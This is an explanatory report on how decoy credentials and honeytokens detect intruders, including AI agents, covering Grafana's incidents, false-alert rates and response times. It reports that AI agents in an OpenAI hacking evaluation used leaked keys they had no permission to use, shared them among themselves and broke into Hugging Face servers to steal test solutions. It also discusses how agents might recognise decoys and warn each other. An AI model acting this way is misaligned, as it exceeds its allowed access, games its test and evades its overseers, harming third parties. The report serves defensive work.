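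The number of decoys in the whole company probably matters less than the number near the intruder, who starts on one machine and reads what is there. If every laptop holds two real keys and one decoy key, an agent that tries every key on its first laptop will raise an alert, however large the company is. A company that puts all its decoys on a few important servers may get no alert until the agent reaches one of them. The contact rate measured in a cyber range is therefore a better guide for a company that plants decoys on every machine than for one that plants them only on a few servers.

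### Two intrusions at Grafana Labs

Grafana has published accounts of two intrusions, and a decoy exposed one of them. According to Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), an intruder exploited a flaw in an automated job on GitHub, where Grafana stores its code, and copied secrets from five repositories. The intruder then ran TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds secrets and checks whether they work. One of the stolen AWS keys was a decoy, and TruffleHog's check triggered an alert on 26 April 2025.

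Grafana had planted some keys that every repository could use and others that belonged to a single repository, so the alert also showed where the intruder got in. The intruder deleted several traces of the attack on GitHub but could not delete Amazon's record of the call.

Grafana Labs adds that TruffleHog recognizes canary keys from Thinkst's free service and skips the call to Amazon that would trigger an alert. Grafana had switched to the paid version, and the same intruder would probably have raised no alert with free keys. In a test range, an evaluator who plants free keys could likewise record no contact from an agent that uses TruffleHog, even if the agent found every key and would have set off paid ones.

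The second intrusion began on 11 May 2026, when malicious code stole credentials from the machines that build Grafana's software. Grafana noticed the same day and replaced all but one of the stolen credentials. Three days later, an intruder used the remaining one to start copying the company's repositories. The security team found out from a ransom demand 43 hours after the copying began. The timeline in Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) contains no canary alert, although the company had said after the first intrusion that it was expanding its use of canary tokens.

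Grafana does not explain why no decoy exposed the copying. The intruder may never have needed to try another key. Copying a repository does not set off a canary key inside it. Grafana also kept many of its canary keys in GitHub's store for secrets, which is not part of the copied code.

### Keys that leak in public

Bourke and Grzelak's 2018 experiment is still the clearest published test of leaked cloud keys, but attackers may have become faster since then. The first attempt to use a key came about 30 minutes after publication, even on the site where people tried most of the keys. GitGuardian claims in the *Product showcase* that current malware tests a stolen credential within seconds, and that one family, Shai-Hulud, searches the whole disk and tests whatever it finds. GitGuardian gives no measurements, and it sells decoys that depend on this behaviour.

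AI agents now collect leaked keys too. OpenAI reports that on 26 May 2026 some of its agents found six exposed keys to accounts at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and used them to create a repository. The agents could reach the internet through a gateway that OpenAI provides for some research work. On 10 July another agent found 14 such keys in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the keys with other agents. A canary among the 14 might well have raised an alert. However, nobody knows how many exposed keys the agents saw and ignored, so this case does not provide a contact rate.

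### The Hugging Face intrusion

The 14 keys helped OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face the next day. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were trying to steal the solutions. They ran code on 41 production servers and, in under 13 hours, went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

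Neither company's account of how it detected the attack mentions a decoy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts the company's security alerts and found a pattern among them. The disclosure does refer to "decoy activity", but this appears to mean distracting activity by the attacker. OpenAI's alerts came from a scan of its internal network, the failure of an overloaded server, and unusual requests to its cloud provider. There may have been no decoys where the agents went, so these accounts don't show that decoys failed.

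Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, lists eleven stages of the attack and names a Tracebit product that might have raised an alert at each. Many of these products are fake credentials for places where the agents looked for real ones. Such alerts are plausible because the agents did test credentials, but Cox matched the decoys to the agents' route after the attack. An agent that has just obtained a server's working credential also has less reason to try a fake one beside it, and in Ghifiardi's first study the agent ignored the decoys, apparently for this reason. Cox admits that a vendor can be expected to think its decoys are hard to avoid.

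The weakness of the early signs is a better argument for decoys. SANS, a security training organization, summarizes a post-mortem for security executives that recommends planting decoys liberally. The agents' first probes were each too minor for anyone to escalate, and Hugging Face had to combine many weak signals to recognize the attack. A single attempt to use a canary credential would have been suspicious by itself.

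### How many alerts would be real

In a company, unlike a range, the share of alerts that are real depends on how often intruders and innocent users touch the decoys. If the company suffers *I* intrusions a year, decoys detect a share *s* of them, and innocent contact causes *F* false alerts a year, then:

Share of alerts that are real = *sI* / (*sI* + *F*)

Suppose each detected intrusion raises one alert. With one intrusion a year, 96% detection and five false alerts a month (60 a year), about 1.6% of alerts come from real intrusions, or 0.96 / (0.96 + 60). With one false alert every 20 months (0.6 a year), the share rises to about 62%, or 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.6).

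| False alerts a month | Real alerts, with one intrusion a year | Real alerts, with one intrusion in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 14% |

The detection rate, which is all that tests in ranges measure, has much less influence on this share. If decoys caught only half of intrusions instead of 96%, the 62% would fall to 45%. The company would miss many more intrusions, but almost half of its alerts would still be real.

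Even 1.6% is manageable if people investigate the alerts, because five a month is a small workload. It becomes a problem if the company wants software to act on each alert without human review.

Planting more decoys usually adds false alerts as well as real ones. A company with 10,000 honeytokens can keep to 0.05 false alerts a month only if each token goes off by mistake at most about once in 17,000 years on average. This is possible for a key that nobody has reason to try, but not for a file that a backup program opens every night.

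### What causes false alerts

Security software is a common cause of false alarms from decoys. A vulnerability scanner connects to every machine it can find, including decoy hosts, and secret scanners may test any key they find. Grafana Labs recommends using few canary keys in public repositories because outside scanners set them off. Backup programs, virus scanners and search indexers open files in bulk, which triggers decoys that send an alert when a file is read, but not those that send one only when the file's contents are used.

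A company can exempt its own scanners from the alerts that decoys trigger, but an intruder who takes over an exempt scanner could then examine the decoys unnoticed. It is safer to exempt only the expected kind of contact at the expected time. For example, a backup program has a reason to read a decoy password file but not to log in with a password from it, so only the reading needs an exemption.

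Curious employees also trigger decoys. Before Grafana announced its canary tokens to staff, a handful of employees set some off while looking around. Announcing the tokens reduces such accidents but may warn a dishonest employee, or an intruder who reads the company's internal messages.

Companies' own AI agents are a newer cause of possible false alerts. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) cites a Microsoft executive who compares these agents to insiders with too many permissions. An agent looking for a way to finish its task may try a decoy key, as a legitimate agent did in one of Ghifiardi's tests. Whether the alert is false depends on what the company wants to detect, since it may want to know that its agent is trying keys nobody gave it even when no intruder is present.

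Staff can also be too quick to dismiss such an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to agents in a security evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had identified the source correctly but underestimated the danger, and agents in later evaluations attacked another company.

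No published study appears to have measured how often innocent contact triggers honeytokens in a working company. GitGuardian claims a "near-zero false-positive rate" without giving a figure, and Grafana does not report the period over which its handful of accidental triggers occurred.

A short trial would not establish the lower false-alert rates in the table. If a company records no false alerts in *n* months, the upper 95% limit on the monthly rate is about 3/*n*. Three months without a false alert are therefore compatible with a rate of one a month, and at that rate only 7% of alerts would be real. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 a month would take five years without a false alert. Sixty similar companies could collect as much data in a month, but the result would be their average, and any one of them might have a higher rate.

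### Whether anyone can respond in time

A warning is useful if the lead time is longer than the alert's delay plus the time the defender needs to act. Tracebit's median lead time is 8 minutes, and Amazon's logging delay may use up several of them. The defender has to read the alert, decide that it is real and revoke the agent's access in the time that remains.

Companies have documented very different speeds:

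| Interval | Length |
| --- | --- |
| Grafana, April 2025: from canary alert to containment | Minutes |
| Grafana, May 2026: from learning of the ransom demand to confirming the intrusion | 9 hours 9 minutes |
| Grafana, May 2026: from learning of the demand to suspending all credentials known to be affected | 11 hours 3 minutes |
| OpenAI, June and July 2026: from the first network alert to taking the compromised server offline | 8 days |

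Grafana may have responded faster in 2025 partly because the canary showed which key the intruder had used and where it came from. In 2026 the team started with a criminal's claim and had to check whether it was true. Two incidents are too few to separate this effect from other differences, but a decoy alert that gives a precise location should shorten the investigation.

The day of the week also matters. Both of Grafana's alarms came on a Saturday, and the agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend. Cox quotes Hugging Face as admitting that its system did not rate the alert serious enough to call the staff on duty. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. Tests that stop timing when the alert arrives cannot detect this kind of failure.

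In a real network, the lead time may be much longer than 8 minutes. OpenAI's agents needed up to 13 hours to go from access to part of one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters. An alert at the start would have given a team as slow as Grafana's in 2026 up to two hours to spare. But the agents had stolen credentials by reading files before they could run code, so the lead time depends on which loss the company most wants to prevent.

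If an agent can cause serious harm before a person can react, the company needs an automatic response, such as revoking a login, isolating one machine or blocking an address. With five false alerts a month, the company would cut off more than 60 innocent users or programs for each intruder it caught. That may be acceptable for a 15-minute block, because an intrusion can do far more damage than 60 short interruptions. But it would be reckless if the response shut down a payment system.

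An attacker who knows about the automatic response could also misuse it, for example by trying a decoy key from an important server so that the defence takes that server offline. The response should therefore depend on the type of contact with the decoy. Cox argues that nobody should have a reason to use a credential planted in a production container (an isolated package of running software), so an attempt to use it is strong grounds for immediate action. A directory search that returns a decoy account among thousands of others is not strong grounds for such action.

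### Attackers who choose their own model and instructions

Evaluators usually run one model with one prompt, while an attacker can combine several models and change the instructions whenever an attack fails. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe an intrusion at Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used OpenAI's models together with Anthropic's Claude. An attacker could have one model search for credentials and another check them for signs of a decoy. Few tests of contact rates have tried this setup.

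The software and instructions around a model can matter as much as the model. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during the same hacking test. Adding the software and instructions from OpenAI's public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The experiments did not measure contact with decoys, but an agent that stays within its assigned targets would have fewer chances to touch one. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to probe their surroundings and join the other agents' message board.

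Attackers can also run many agents at once. If each of 20 agents independently has a 10% chance of touching a decoy, the chance that at least one will is 88%. A large group may therefore be easier to detect than a single careful agent. But the first agent to recognize a decoy can warn the rest. OpenAI's agents shared stolen keys and working techniques through their message board, and could have shared a list of suspicious credentials the same way. If the agent had already tried the decoy, its warning would come too late to prevent the first alert, but it would reduce the alerts that help a defender locate the other agents.

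### Upkeep and slow adoption

An evaluator can build a fresh range for every run, but a company's decoys have to keep working for years. They can be lost when employees leave, administrators replace laptops, or projects move to other servers. GitGuardian, which sells automatic decoy replacement, argues that a decoy that disappears unnoticed is worse than none because the team still believes it has protection.

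The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials of decoys with 121 organizations and 14 suppliers. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that the programme included ten product trials, in settings from cloud services to industrial systems. Most participants thought decoys could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of attack. The NCSC warned that badly configured decoys may miss intruders or even give them a way in, and that decoys need regular adjustment as the network changes. Without a clear strategy, an organization may get noise instead of useful alerts.

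The trials don't settle whether contact rates from test ranges apply to companies, because the NCSC found that measures of actual results were lacking. It also found that suppliers used inconsistent terms and that organizations struggled to get impartial advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 90% of organizations preferred not to reveal that they use decoys, which may partly explain why so few cases like Grafana's are public.

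The NCSC plans to collect much more evidence. Its targets include 20,000 simple decoys in internal networks, 200,000 in cloud environments and two million honeytokens. If participants record successful detections, false alerts and missed intrusions, the results could provide the first estimates based on more than a few companies.

Most security teams have treated decoys as optional. Zeltser, who favours them, has not seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy that requires them, so teams must find time for them alongside measures that are mandatory. A Forrester analyst said in 2018 that companies saw decoys as one more thing to look after. In 2019, a Gartner analyst advised buyers to check suppliers' claims about how many hours the products take to maintain.

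The market for separate decoy products also shrank. Larger companies bought four of the five suppliers that one analyst recommended in 2021. SentinelOne bought Attivo, for example, and Proofpoint bought Illusive. Some of the technology survived as a feature of products that protect accounts or data. This may suit companies that don't want to maintain another system, but Zeltser's history doesn't show how many of them turn the feature on.

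Zeltser says interest in decoys has revived because AI helps attackers find unpatched weaknesses and move faster, and because companies want to monitor their own AI agents. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its first detailed guide to decoys in 2026. Zeltser still doubts decoys will become standard, since the same developments give security teams other urgent work. He suggests adding them to projects that already have staff and money, such as one to protect passwords and keys.

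### Which results carry over

Planted credentials also work outside test ranges. The intruder at Grafana, the people who collected leaked keys in 2018 and the criminal agents that Amazon observed all tried them. OpenAI's agents also tested real keys that they had no permission to use. In each case the attacker had to try a key to find out what it could do, and an attacker in a large company's network would have to do the same.

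Some effects should also have the same direction in enterprise networks. An agent that opens more files has more chances to touch a decoy in any network, and an agent that needs a password is more likely to try a fake one if it hasn't already found a real one. The effect of warning an agent about decoys is harder to predict, because it depends on what the agent loses by making a mistake.

The 95.9% from Tracebit's benchmark and the 100% from its ARTEX tests should not be used as forecasts, because they depend on where Tracebit put the decoys and what it told the agents. A company that wants its own figure could have an AI agent attack a copy of part of its network, starting from an ordinary employee's account. It would have to measure false alerts separately in the real network, where people are working. It could also set off a decoy on a Saturday night, without telling the staff on duty,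 and time how long they take to revoke the key.
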